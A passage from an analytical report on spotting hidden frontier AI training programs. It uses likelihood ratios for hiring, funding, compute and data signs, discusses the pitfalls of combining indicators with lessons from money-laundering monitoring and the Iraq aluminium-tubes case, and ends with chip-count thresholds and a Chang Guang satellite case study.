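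Nscale, which operates data centers, raised $2.4 billion in the third quarter, and Fluidstack, which runs a cloud platform, raised $1.5 billion. Neither has a model on Epoch's list, but a customer may well use their machines for frontier training. Flagging Nscale as a developer would be a false positive, though flagging one of its sites might be correct. An analyst therefore has to say whether a flag concerns the owner, the building or the tenant.

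Inflection AI had a real program that it later stopped. The company raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and announced a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips. That November it reported training Inflection-2 with about 10^25 FLOP, which was near the frontier at the time. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to adapting AI for business customers. Its new chief executive, Sean White, said later that year that it was no longer trying to build next-generation models. The $1.3 billion round remains in the funding databases, so a flag that was correct in 2023 becomes a false positive if nobody reviews it.

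### Money committed to computing

A company's spending on computing is better evidence of a frontier program than the amount it has raised. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI. No ordinary application company spends on that scale. But the total includes the cost of serving customers, so an analyst can't tell from it how much went into training.

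Investors have also made large computing contracts a less distinctive sign of a frontier developer. KPMG's third-quarter figures show AI money spreading from models into computing, data centers, chips and energy. The companies that receive it sign the same supply contracts as frontier developers, for more than many developers could afford. It helps to know whether a company will use the computing itself or rent it out, and how the bill compares with its revenue. A company that spends $500 million a year on computing for its own use, with hardly any paying customers, must be doing something other than serving them. It may be training models, but it may also be running scientific simulations or have a product that failed to sell.

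Most of this spending is private. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag large hardware purchases, much as US banks already file suspicious activity reports on possible money laundering. They cite one such report from the early 2010s that led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. Scher would extend financial intelligence to hiring and chip rentals, which would matter for an organisation that trains on rented machines and never buys hardware. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) rates financial and procurement intelligence as very well suited to finding training spread across many sites, but concludes that no single intelligence tool would defeat a determined state.

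An outsider without access to bank records has to rely on company accounts, leaks and announced contracts. Public companies publish accounts, but the start-ups an analyst most wants to check usually don't.

### Data purchases

Frontier developers collect text for pre-training, some of it under licence from publishers, and pay people to write or rate answers for later stages of training. Increasingly, they also want reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings, such as a mock office computer, where a model practises tasks and receives a score.

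Ordinary companies buy much of the same data as frontier developers. A hospital supplier pays people to label scans, a retailer pays them to label product photographs, and a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model needs rated answers. No public register of licensing or labelling contracts exists, so nobody can work out what share of AI businesses buys licensed data or labelling, and the likelihood ratio for these purchases is a guess. Publishers announce only the licensing deals that both sides want known.

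Hiring gives a partial view of labelling. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 open human-data roles at xAI in March 2026, but no dedicated labelling roles at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They write that the other developers also rely on human labelling at scale, but tend to outsource it or make the hiring less visible. Four developers is a tiny sample, but if one in four frontier developers advertises for labellers, such advertising is evidence of a frontier program only if fewer than a quarter of ordinary AI businesses do it. If 10 percent do, the likelihood ratio is 2.5.

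Purchases of training environments may better distinguish frontier developers from other companies. Anthropic had a team building environments and managing outside vendors, and a company that only builds applications has less reason to buy them in quantity. But fine-tuning firms use them too, and developers can make some of this material themselves. OpenAI was hiring researchers to train models with simulators, feedback from other models, and self-play, in which a model learns by competing or working with copies of itself. None of these methods requires a purchase that outsiders could see.

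### Working values

The table gives illustrative values for the pool of 10,000 organisations that already do noticeable AI work. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for a sign's absence, which is the share of real programs without the sign divided by the share of other candidates without it. If the ratio is well below 1, the sign's absence is evidence against a frontier program.

| Sign | Real programs | Other AI businesses | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
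|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI job posting | 95% | 90% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Roles in large-scale pre-training or cluster engineering | 80% | 5% | 16 | 0.2 |
| Funding round of $100 million or more in the past year | 40% | 6% | 7 | 0.6 |
| At least $100 million a year on computing for its own use | 90% | 3% | 30 | 0.1 |
| Advertises for data labellers | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Only two of these entries are based on measurements. The 25 percent for labellers comes from Denain and Hutcheson's four developers. The 6 percent for funding rounds is based on the 299 large rounds CB Insights counted in one quarter. If half of them went to AI businesses and the quarter was typical, AI businesses raise about 600 large rounds a year. The other entries are judgments, and someone who knows the industry could reasonably halve or double the two largest ratios.

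At a base rate of 20 in 10,000, the pre-training roles alone raise the probability of a frontier program from 0.2 percent to about 3 percent, and the spending on computing alone raises it to about 6 percent. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios would be a mistake, because a company that spends heavily on computing will usually hire people to run it.

Averages also hide the lookalikes that cause most false positives. The next table, also based on judgment, describes how four common types of lookalike would appear to an analyst.

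| Lookalike | Narrow hiring | Large round | Spending on computing | Data purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | Rare | Common | Mostly fees for using others' models | Some |
| Firm that fine-tunes others' models | Training roles, seldom for pre-training | Some | Modest | Common |
| Cloud provider | Cluster engineers, seldom pre-training | Common | Very large, mostly for customers | Rare |
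| Quantitative trading firm | Both, for models of markets | Rare | Large, for its own use | Common, mostly market data |

Application companies are the easiest to rule out, because most of them don't show the narrow signs. A fine-tuning firm can look like a frontier developer until the analyst checks how much computing it uses. Cloud providers match a frontier developer on clusters and spending, but few of them recruit people to pre-train language models. Quantitative trading firms, which use statistical models to trade, are the hardest to rule out. They can hire people to run clusters and train models, spend heavily on their own computing, and have strong commercial reasons for secrecy.

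Ruling out trading firms as a class risks missing a real AI program. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is backed by High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund. Dismissing a trading firm's chips and engineers as ordinary trading infrastructure is usually correct, but it would have been a mistake with High-Flyer.

### Programs inside very large companies

The same signs can fail to reveal a program when its parent company is large enough. Half of the largest US job advertisers already have an AI posting, so one more reveals little. At US firms with any AI postings, an average of 41 percent of job advertisements mention AI, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Suppose a company has 5,000 openings, of which 2,050 mention AI. If it starts a frontier team with 50 research vacancies, about as many as OpenAI had, its count of AI advertisements rises by 2.4 percent. Ordinary month-to-month changes in hiring could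 easily be larger.

A company that invests $20 billion a quarter in data centers could pay for a $100 million training run with half a percent of one quarter's budget. It wouldn't need a funding round, and it could use machines bought for its cloud business. A visible jump in hiring or spending at such a company may have a high likelihood ratio, but real programs will seldom produce one, so its absence does little to rule out a program.

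Parent companies also take over functions that would otherwise make a developer visible. Google's sales organisation distributes DeepMind's models, so Denain and Hutcheson could learn little about sales from DeepMind's vacancies. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, make a similar point about Qwen and Seed, the model teams inside Alibaba and ByteDance. They also mention Meituan, a food-delivery and services company that built a language model with 560 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Few analysts would have listed a delivery company as a candidate, though Meituan may not qualify as a frontier program, because parameter counts don't establish how much computing the training took. The model was already public, and they did not learn of it from job postings.

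A team's name, research papers and job postings may stand out even when its parent company's totals do not. ByteDance's Seed team, for example, advertised for someone with experience of large-scale training on Chinese-made chips. Analysts can use this evidence only if they already know which team to look at.

### Small developers that show little

A threshold meant to filter out noise can also exclude a small developer. DeepSeek had 47 job postings in Wu and colleagues' June 2026 data, about 3 percent of the total from the six companies they studied. A rule that ignored companies with fewer than 100 AI postings would have missed one of China's best-known developers.

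Looking for advertisements for senior staff would also be a poor way to find frontier developers in China. American frontier developers asked for 5.5 years of experience on average, while the Chinese companies asked for 1.6, counting advertisements that stated no requirement as zero. Nearly a fifth of the Chinese engineering vacancies were for campus recruits. An analyst used to American hiring could mistake a Chinese frontier developer's advertisements for those of a routine graduate program.

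The content of DeepSeek's job postings gave the company away. One was for a data center role in Inner Mongolia. Moonshot, similarly, was advertising for people to procure cloud computing and data centers. For small companies, one such posting is more informative than the total number of postings, though a developer that wanted to stay hidden could fill the job privately.

Hiring may become a weaker sign for every developer. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect. A program could then grow without recruiting many people, and a low vacancy count would be even weaker evidence of what its computers were doing.

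## Does combining weak signs solve the problem?

Spending on computing, the strongest sign so far, raises the probability of a frontier program only to about 6 percent. An analyst who finds a large funding round, specialist hiring and data purchases at the same company will feel more confident than that. Combining several signs into one judgment or probability is called indicator fusion, and how much it helps depends on whether the signs are independent.

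### Multiplying the ratios

To combine signs, the analyst converts each one into a likelihood ratio, multiplies the starting odds by every ratio, and converts the result into a probability. The earlier pool had 20 real programs among 10,000 organisations, so the starting odds are 1 to 499. Suppose that a large funding round, a burst of specialist hiring and large data purchases each appear at 90 percent of real programs and 10 percent of other organisations. Each sign then has a likelihood ratio of 9.

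| Signs seen | Odds | Probability of a frontier program |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 499 | 0.2% |
| Funding | 9 to 499 | 1.8% |
| Funding and hiring | 81 to 499 | 14% |
| Funding, hiring and data purchases | 729 to 499 | 59% |

Missing signs belong in the calculation too. Only 10 percent of real programs lack a given sign, compared with 90 percent of other organisations, so its absence has a ratio of one-ninth and cancels one sign that is present. If a company has raised money and hired specialists but has bought no data, the odds go back to 9 to 499. An analyst who counts only the signs that are present would report a probability of 14 percent instead of 1.8 percent. The 14 percent is correct only if the analyst had no way of checking for data purchases.

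Multiplying the ratios for several weak signs can quickly produce a high probability. The illustrative ratios given earlier were 16 for pre-training roles, 30 for spending on computing and 7 for large funding rounds. Their product is 3,360, which would give a company with all three signs an 87 percent chance of having a frontier AI program.

An analyst can check such a figure by counting. If the percentages behind those ratios are right, about six real programs show all three signs, and fewer than one ordinary company in the pool does. If the analyst can name six ordinary companies that show all three, the probability falls to about half. Waymo, the robotaxi developer, might well be one of them, and a few large trading firms with outside investors could be others.

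### Signs with a common cause

The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent within each group. An ordinary company with one sign must be no more likely than other ordinary companies to have the next, and the same must be true among real programs. Business signs seldom meet that condition. For example, a company that has just raised $200 million will spend it mostly on staff, computing and data, whether it is building a frontier model or a customer-service product, so the funding round causes the hiring and the data purchases.

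When signs overlap, the analyst has to ask what each one adds once the others are known:

ratio for funding and hiring = ratio for funding × ratio for hiring among funded companies

Suppose that 90 percent of funded frontier programs are hiring specialists, and that 45 percent of funded ordinary companies are too. Hiring then multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 9. If data purchases also only double the odds for funded companies that are hiring specialists, the final odds are 36 to 499, a probability of 6.7 percent instead of 59 percent.

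The probability drops only because more ordinary companies show all three signs. About 15 real programs show all three in both calculations, but the number of ordinary companies that do rises from about 10 if the signs are independent to about 200 with the overlap. In the extreme case where every funded company hires and buys data, those two signs add no information and the probability stays at 1.8 percent.

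An analyst can measure how much the signs overlap without finding any secret programs. They could sample a hundred recently funded AI companies that are known not to train large models and count how many also recruit specialists and buy data.

Combining two signs can provide stronger evidence when different kinds of lookalike show different signs, as cloud providers and fine-tuning firms do. Suppose that 10 percent of ordinary organisations show each sign, but only 0.5 percent show both, half as many as chance would produce. The combined likelihood ratio is then 162 instead of 81, and the probability that an organisation showing both signs has a frontier program is 25 percent instead of 14. An analyst choosing what to monitor should therefore look for pairs of signs that ordinary companies rarely show together.

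Baker and colleagues built their plan for verifying a treaty around six layers that they describe as largely independent. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own. A state that got past a device that intercepts data passing between chips would still have to stop employees from reporting the violation. But whistleblower programs and staff interviews both depend on how loyal the insiders are and how well they lie, so a disciplined workforce could defeat both. Among signs available to outsiders, power use and heat may be more independent of hiring and funding, because the machines produce them.

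### Any sign or all signs

Analysts often combine signs without calculating anything, using a rule such as "flag every organisation that shows at least one sign" or "flag only those that show all of them". The table shows the results of applying three such rules to the same 10,000 organisations. The last two columns assume that an ordinary company with one sign has a 45 percent chance of showing each of the others, as in the example above.

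| Rule | Real programs missed (of 20) | Wrong flags, independent signs | Precision | Wrong flags, overlapping signs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three signs | Almost none | 2,705 | 0.7% | 1,849 | 1.1% |
| At least two | 0.6 | 279 | 6.5% | 943 | 2.0% |
| All three | 5.4 | 10 | 59% | 202 | 6.7% |

Requiring all three signs misses more than a quarter of the real programs. If the signs are independent, the resulting list is short and mostly correct. If they overlap, the rule still misses five programs, and 93 percent of the flags are wrong. Only the any-sign rule produces fewer mistakes when signs overlap, because the signs then cluster in the same ordinary companies instead of spreading across the pool.

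The numbers in the column of missed programs are probably too low. They are calculated as if the signs were independent, so that a real program without a funding round would probably still advertise jobs. But a secret government program is likely to have no investors, no public vacancies and no announced data deals. If the same two of the 20 programs lack all three signs, the any-sign rule misses both, and adding a fourth or fifth sign of the same kind won't find them.

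### What banks have learned from suspicious payments

Banks have combined weak signs on a large scale for decades because the law requires them to look for money laundering and report it. In 2026 an informal proposal called "AML for AI" (AML stands for anti-money laundering) suggested a similar approach for large training runs. It would collect company registrations, import records, building permits, grid connection requests, job postings, satellite images and water use data, and link them in one network of connected organisations. The proposal is a rough sketch and gives no error rates.

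Linking records could be useful. If one shell company leases a site and another imports servers, a shared owner may be far stronger evidence than either transaction alone. But many of the proposed records would describe the same building. A new data center needs a permit, a grid connection, staff and often water, and it appears on satellite images, so after the first of these records, the others may add little.

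Bank monitoring has a discouraging record. *Tide* (2026), a paper on generating test data for this field, cites "false positive rates often exceeding 95%" for systems built on fixed rules, such as flagging every transfer above a certain amount. The figure appears to mean that more than 95 percent of alerts are wrong, or a precision below 5 percent, because a false-positive rate as this report uses the term would mean that banks flag more than 95 percent of their innocent customers.

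An experiment in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) shows the any-sign problem. The synthetic test data contained 1.43 million transactions, of which 1,697 were laundering. That is about one in 840, not far from the one in 500 in the AI example. One rule flagged any transaction that was unusually large or crossed a border. It produced about 150,000 alerts and caught 525 of the laundering transactions. Only 0.35 percent of the alerts were correct, and the rule missed more than two-thirds of the laundering.

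By contrast, a machine-learning model set to a strict threshold raised only 72 alerts, 64 of them correct, but missed 1,633 laundering transactions, or 96 percent. Combining several detectors into a single score produced 65 alerts, 59 of them correct. Precision rose from 89 to 91 percent, but the combined system caught five fewer cases. Combining the detectors added very little here, perhaps because the best one already used most of the information in the data.

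Fixed rules can do much better when the target is narrow. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who move criminal money through their own accounts. Five rule-based reports were already producing 211 alerts a month, 61 percent of them correct. The new system produced 302 a month, 89 percent of them correct. These are live results, but the system's developers reported them, and they don't show how many mules both systems missed. An institution looking for mules can also see its customers' transactions and watch a doubtful account for a few weeks, whereas an outside analyst of AI programs can't observe the chips this way.

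Gains from better software look smaller when most alerts are wrong. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review, cites a study in which AI models cut false positives by 30 percent. If 95 of every 100 alerts were wrong, that cut would raise precision only from 5 to 7 percent. The review also cites a model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB that halved manual reviews but missed 20 percent of suspicious cases.

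Banks also seldom learn which of their reports were useful. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that law enforcement agencies largely don't record how they use the reports, so the Treasury bureau that collects them can't give banks comprehensive feedback. GAO (2024) added that the government lacks comprehensive data on financial crime, which makes it hard to know whether efforts to combat it work. An earlier GAO study found that banks and other depository institutions filed about 163,000 reports in 2000 and 649,000 in 2007. Officials and bankers attributed the increase partly to automated systems that could flag several indicators at once.

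### Why a dozen known programs are too few to learn from

Researchers can train a money-laundering detector on past transactions labelled as criminal or innocent. An equivalent detector for frontier programs would have to learn from the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, or perhaps a few dozen cases under a looser definition.

Twelve developers are too few to estimate even one sign's rate precisely. If 11 of the 12 show a sign, the measured rate is 92 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 62 percent to almost 100. The rate among ordinary companies is easier to estimate precisely because there are thousands to sample. Even so, if five companies in a sample of 100 show the sign, the 95 percent interval is still about 2 to 11 percent.

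Small errors in the ratios grow when the analyst multiplies them. If each of the three ratios of 9 is really 4.5, a company with all three signs has a 15 percent chance of being a frontier program, instead of 59 percent. If each is really 18, the chance is 92 percent. An analyst who can't tell whether a ratio is 4.5 or 18 therefore can't say whether such a company is probably a frontier program.

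A model that learned the overlaps from data would need far more cases. Ten yes-or-no signs can occur in 1,024 combinations, and 12 programs can cover at most 12 of them. A model that searched through many signs would also find meaningless patterns. If it examined 10,000 irrelevant facts, each true of half of all companies, two or three should be true of all 12 developers by chance.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Most developers on Epoch's list sell AI models, so a statistical model might learn to recognise product launches and sales teams, which would be missing from the secret programs that analysts most want to find. Some of the negative examples might also be wrong, because a company labelled as ordinary could have a program that nobody knows about.

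Analysts could look for unusual organisations without using labelled cases. The Rwandan paper tested three such methods, which learn what normal transactions look like and flag departures from it. One was uninformative when limited to about one alert per 10,000 transactions, and all three did worse than models trained on labelled cases. Looking for unusual organisations could also flag companies that have no frontier program and miss programs inside large cloud providers.

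### Drawing the connections by hand

A Bayesian network is a diagram of how signs influence one another, with a probability attached to each link. In the running example, an analyst would draw an arrow from "frontier program" to each of the three signs, and arrows from funding to both hiring and data purchases. The calculation then gives hiring less weight at a company that has just raised money.

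The diagram reduces the number of probabilities the analyst has to supply. Describing every possible overlap among ten signs takes 1,023 numbers for real programs and another 1,023 for ordinary organisations. If each sign depends directly on at most one other sign, each group needs only 19.

The analyst still has to supply those numbers, and with so few known programs many will be guesses. But a colleague who disputes one guess can change it and see how the result changes. For example, if the colleague thinks that only 20 percent of funded ordinary companies hire specialists, and that 20 percent of those also buy data, then hiring and data purchases each multiply the odds by 4.5 instead of 2. The probability for a company with all three signs rises from 6.7 to 27 percent. The network can't account for a connection that the analyst forgot to draw. If the reports of hiring, funding and data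 purchases all came from one mistaken news article and the analyst missed that link, the calculation would count the mistake three times.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies combined weak signs of a secret program and reached the wrong conclusion. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy called 7075-T6. The CIA judged that the tubes were most likely for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Most US intelligence agencies came to treat the tubes as compelling evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program.

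The tubes also had an ordinary military use. The Department of Energy, home to the government's main nuclear experts, concluded that they were more likely meant for Iraq's 81-millimetre rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed. After the invasion, American investigators found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear program after 1991 and concluded that rockets best explained the purchase. Some details still puzzled them, such as why Iraq kept seeking high-precision tubes abroad while its rocket makers accepted cruder ones made at home.

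Two official inquiries examined the mistake. Kerr's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the information available at the time had pointed to rockets. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported the following year, and its *Case Study* of Iraq goes through the reasoning in detail.

CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts gave great weight to the fact that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges. But the likelihood ratio depends just as much on how often a country without a nuclear program would buy them. Fourteen countries, including Russia and Switzerland, had used the same alloy in rockets, and Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it did too. Suppose there was an 80 percent chance that Iraq would order such tubes just for its rockets, and an 85 percent chance if it also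 had a nuclear program. The ratio would be about 1.06, so the order would be almost no evidence of a nuclear program.

The CIA also gained confidence from what looked like a second opinion. The army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, judged that the tubes were poor choices for rockets. But its two main rocket analysts later said they hadn't known the dimensions of Iraq's rockets, which the tubes matched exactly. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

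Some of the comparisons resembled an any-sign rule. *Technical Difficulties* (Levi 2004) describes how analysts matched the diameter of the tubes to one old centrifuge design, and their length and thickness to another. An analyst who can compare each measurement with a different design can find a match for almost any tube. The size of the order caused a similar dispute. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), the CIA inferred from it that Iraq planned a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges. The Energy Department thought such a large order made centrifuges less likely, because no country seeking a bomb had ever run so many.

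Once the CIA had reached its conclusion, its analysts interpreted later evidence in light of it. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the agency called this a cover story and counted it as further support. But an honest buyer and a dishonest one would both have said "rockets", so the statement had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should have barely changed the odds. Likewise, a trading firm's explanation that its chips are for market research is not evidence of a hidden AI program.

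Other dual-use signs seemed to strengthen the case. Iraq was trying to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, had reassembled some of its nuclear scientists, and was putting up buildings at suspect sites. The WMD Commission found that each of these signs rested on thin reporting. Two sources had said the magnets were probably for missiles, and workers whom the estimate linked to Iraq's old centrifuge program had worked on a different enrichment method. The Energy Department was right about the tubes, but it still concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, based on these signs and a report about uranium from Niger that later proved to rest on forged documents.

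Signs also overlapped in ways that analysts didn't notice. A senior chemical-weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq had few chemical weapons. Reports of mobile biological-weapons laboratories changed their minds, because they thought a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. Those reports came mainly from a single informant, codenamed Curveball, who had invented them. Satellite coverage of Iraqi weapons sites also more than doubled between 2001 and 2002. Analysts who didn't know this saw more activity in the images and thought that Iraq was doing more. An analyst who starts checking a flagged data center every week could likewise see more deliveries and wrongly conclude that deliveries had increased.

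After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies discovered that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program, so it was reasonable to start with higher odds for Iraq than for most countries. The commission didn't blame analysts for their suspicion, but it criticized them for letting it harden until they in effect required proof that Iraq had no weapons.

### Comparing explanations side by side

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, developed analysis of competing hypotheses to prevent this kind of reasoning. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, compares each piece of evidence with all of them, and gives most weight to evidence that fits only one. The table applies this method to the tubes, using facts from the commission.

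| Evidence | If the tubes were for centrifuges | If the tubes were for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| 7075-T6 alloy | Expected | Expected |
| Same dimensions as tubes in Iraq's existing rockets | A coincidence | Expected |
| Tight manufacturing tolerances | Odd, since Iraq's earlier centrifuges had needed tighter ones | Possible, since inexperienced engineers often over-specify |
| Price of up to $17.50 a tube | Uninformative, since a US maker quoted $19.27 | Uninformative |
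| Iraq's statement that they were for rockets | Expected | Expected |

Only the dimensions clearly distinguish the two explanations, and they favour rockets. The alloy and Iraq's statement fit both, so neither deserved much weight.

For a suspected AI program, the columns would be specific lookalikes, such as a cloud provider, a trading firm or a company that fine-tunes other developers' models. "Ordinary business" is too vague a column, because almost any evidence would fit it. The method doesn't produce a probability. It also doesn't correct for overlap between pieces of evidence, so an analyst who counted entries could still count one fact several times.

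Comparing explanations also helps only if people are willing to act on the result. The October 2002 intelligence estimate recorded the dissent over the tubes, but most agencies kept their view. The commission encouraged formal groups to argue the contrary case, but called such mechanisms "at best, an incomplete solution" unless analysts also test each piece of evidence as it arrives. The table above would have been of little use without its second row. The Energy Department published the dimensions of Iraq's rocket tubes in August 2001, but the army's rocket analysts said they never received the report.

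## What can chip counts rule in or out?

A secret government program may show none of the business signs, but it can't train a frontier model without enough AI chips, whether it buys them, rents them or smuggles them past export controls. An analyst who can show that an organisation has too few chips can rule it out, however many other signs it shows.

### From operations to chips and megawatts

Nvidia's H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. Real runs fall well short of that peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. If a run achieves 40 percent of the peak and lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip contributes:

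10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A training run at the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 32,000 H100s, and one at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,200.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, an AI data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, because servers, networking and cooling use electricity too. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, slightly below that estimate, the larger run needs about 42 megawatts (MW) and the smaller one about 4 MW. The table shows how the power requirement falls if the developer is willing to wait.

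| Training run | 90 days | 180 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 chips, 4 MW | 1,600 chips, 2 MW | 800 chips, 1 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 chips, 42 MW | 16,000 chips, 21 MW | 7,900 chips, 10 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 161,000 chips, 209 MW | 80,000 chips, 104 MW | 40,000 chips, 52 MW |

*H100s and power needed at 40 percent utilisation.*

The bottom row is about the size of xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of.

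Newer chips are more powerful, so a purchase order that lists only the number of chips is hard to interpret. Analysts therefore convert each fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI counts Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100s, so about 14,000 TPUv7s could replace the 32,000 H100s. By January 2026, the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

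Newer chips also need less power for the same work. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 103,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.9 kilowatts each in 2023 and 1.1 in 2025. At those rates, 32,000 H100-equivalents would draw 62 megawatts with the older mix and 35 megawatts with the newer one. Both ratios depend on Epoch's assumptions about which chips OpenAI was using, so they are not independent measurements of efficiency.

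The conversion can overstate some chips' performance. Epoch compares peak speeds, mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, and a chip with slow memory or poor connections to other chips may achieve much less in a real run. This error doesn't make an analyst more likely to rule out a candidate wrongly, because the candidate looks stronger than it is.

### How few is too few?

An analyst estimating what an organisation probably did should use realistic assumptions like those above, but ruling out a run requires assuming the best performance the hardware allows. Even if H100s ran at their full 16-bit peak for a year without interruption, a 10^26 run would need about 3,200 of them. Developers can also train partly in 8-bit arithmetic, at which the H100 is about twice as fast, which lowers the minimum to about 1,600. An organisation with access to fewer than 1,600 H100-equivalents therefore can't have reached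 10^26 within a year. One with between 1,600 and 32,000 would have needed more time or better engineering than the standard calculation assumes, so a count in that range makes a run less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Among the business signs, the strongest evidence against a program was the absence of heavy spending on computing, with a likelihood ratio of 0.1. A true shortage of chips has a ratio of zero, so no evidence of hiring or funding can outweigh it. But analysts can only estimate how many chips an organisation has, and the estimate may be wrong. Suppose their method wrongly reports a shortage at 5 percent of real frontier programs, perhaps because those programs rent machines under another name, and correctly reports one at 95 percent of ordinary organisations. A reported shortage then has a ratio of about 0.05, which lowers the probability that a candidate is a frontier program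 from 50 percent to about 5 percent.

Counting only the chips an organisation owns would be the most serious mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, so a test based on ownership would have ruled out two of the world's leading developers. The Epoch AI estimates below cover the chips that five developers own or rent for research, training and inference.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
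|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Some of these intervals are wide because developers rarely disclose their chips, so Epoch has to estimate the counts from power capacity and spending. The width doesn't matter here, because even the lowest figure, 551,000, is about 17 times what a 10^26 run needs. Precise counts are worth the effort only when a candidate is close to the threshold.

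A candidate can also leave the excluded range quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, and a company can rent a large cluster faster than it can build one. A finding that an organisation has too few chips should therefore be dated and should expire. It also applies only to training, because an organisation could run a frontier model on a modest number of chips if it downloaded or stole the weights.

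### Chang Guang's sixteen chips

In December 2026 several news organisations relayed a CNBC investigation of Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese company that operates the Jilin-1 network of Earth-observation satellites. Several of the company's features could get it flagged as a frontier AI program. It has military customers and a huge store of data that few others can match. It also trained its own foundation model (a general model that others can adapt to many tasks) and used Nvidia A800 chips, which US rules no longer allow Nvidia to sell to China without a licence.

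*CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng et al., 2025) describes five versions of a model that a team of mostly Chang Guang researchers trained on 15 million satellite images. The largest version has 1.1 billion parameters, and the five together have 2.1 billion, compared with 560 billion for Meituan's language model. The team used 16 A800s over 150 days.

The CGEarthEye paper reports using 16 A800 chips for 150 days. An A800 performs about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second at its peak, a little under a third of an H100's speed. At that speed, 16 of them would deliver about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, which is less than 1/600 of 10^26 and about 1/60 of 10^25. Over 150 days, the maximum is about 6.5 × 10^22. At 40 percent utilisation, the total would be about 2.6 × 10^22, roughly a quarter of the European Commission's 10^23 mark for general-purpose models. These figures are enough to show that CGEarthEye isn't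 a frontier model.

The calculation is less conclusive about the company, because Chang Guang may have chips that the paper doesn't mention and has access to other companies' chips. CNBC found that a data center majority-owned by Capital Online, a Beijing cloud company, processes the Jilin-1 data, as More reports in *Nvidia chips trained Chinese satellite AI linked to Iran's attacks*. Capital Online said in February 2025 that it operated more than 20,000 graphics processors, 90 percent of them made by Nvidia. If all 20,000 were A800s, they would equal about 6,200 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, enough for a 10^25 run in 90 days or a 10^26 run in about 15 months. Nobody has reported which models they are, and Capital Online's other customers would need some of them. Nothing suggests that Chang Guang rented that much of the fleet, but the use of 16 chips in one paper doesn't rule it out.

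The case may still matter to export-control officials. Nvidia could legally supply A800s to commercial customers in China in 2022 and 2023, but sales to military users were already illegal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*. UA.News' *Nvidia chips used to train AI for satellite purchased by Iran* notes that it is unknown when Chang Guang acquired its chips, and Business Today found no evidence that Nvidia knowingly broke export law.

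The United States has sanctioned Chang Guang twice, in 2023 for supplying satellite images to Russian forces and in May 2026 over images that Washington believes helped Iran strike American bases. China's foreign ministry denies the Iranian link. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had bought one of the company's Jilin-1 satellites, but Tom's Hardware points out that CNBC did not show that this satellite used any AI. A model that spots aircraft and ships can be militarily useful with a tiny fraction of the computing power that frontier models use. Officials worried about weapons could therefore be right to investigate Chang Guang, even though flagging it as a frontier program would be a false positive.

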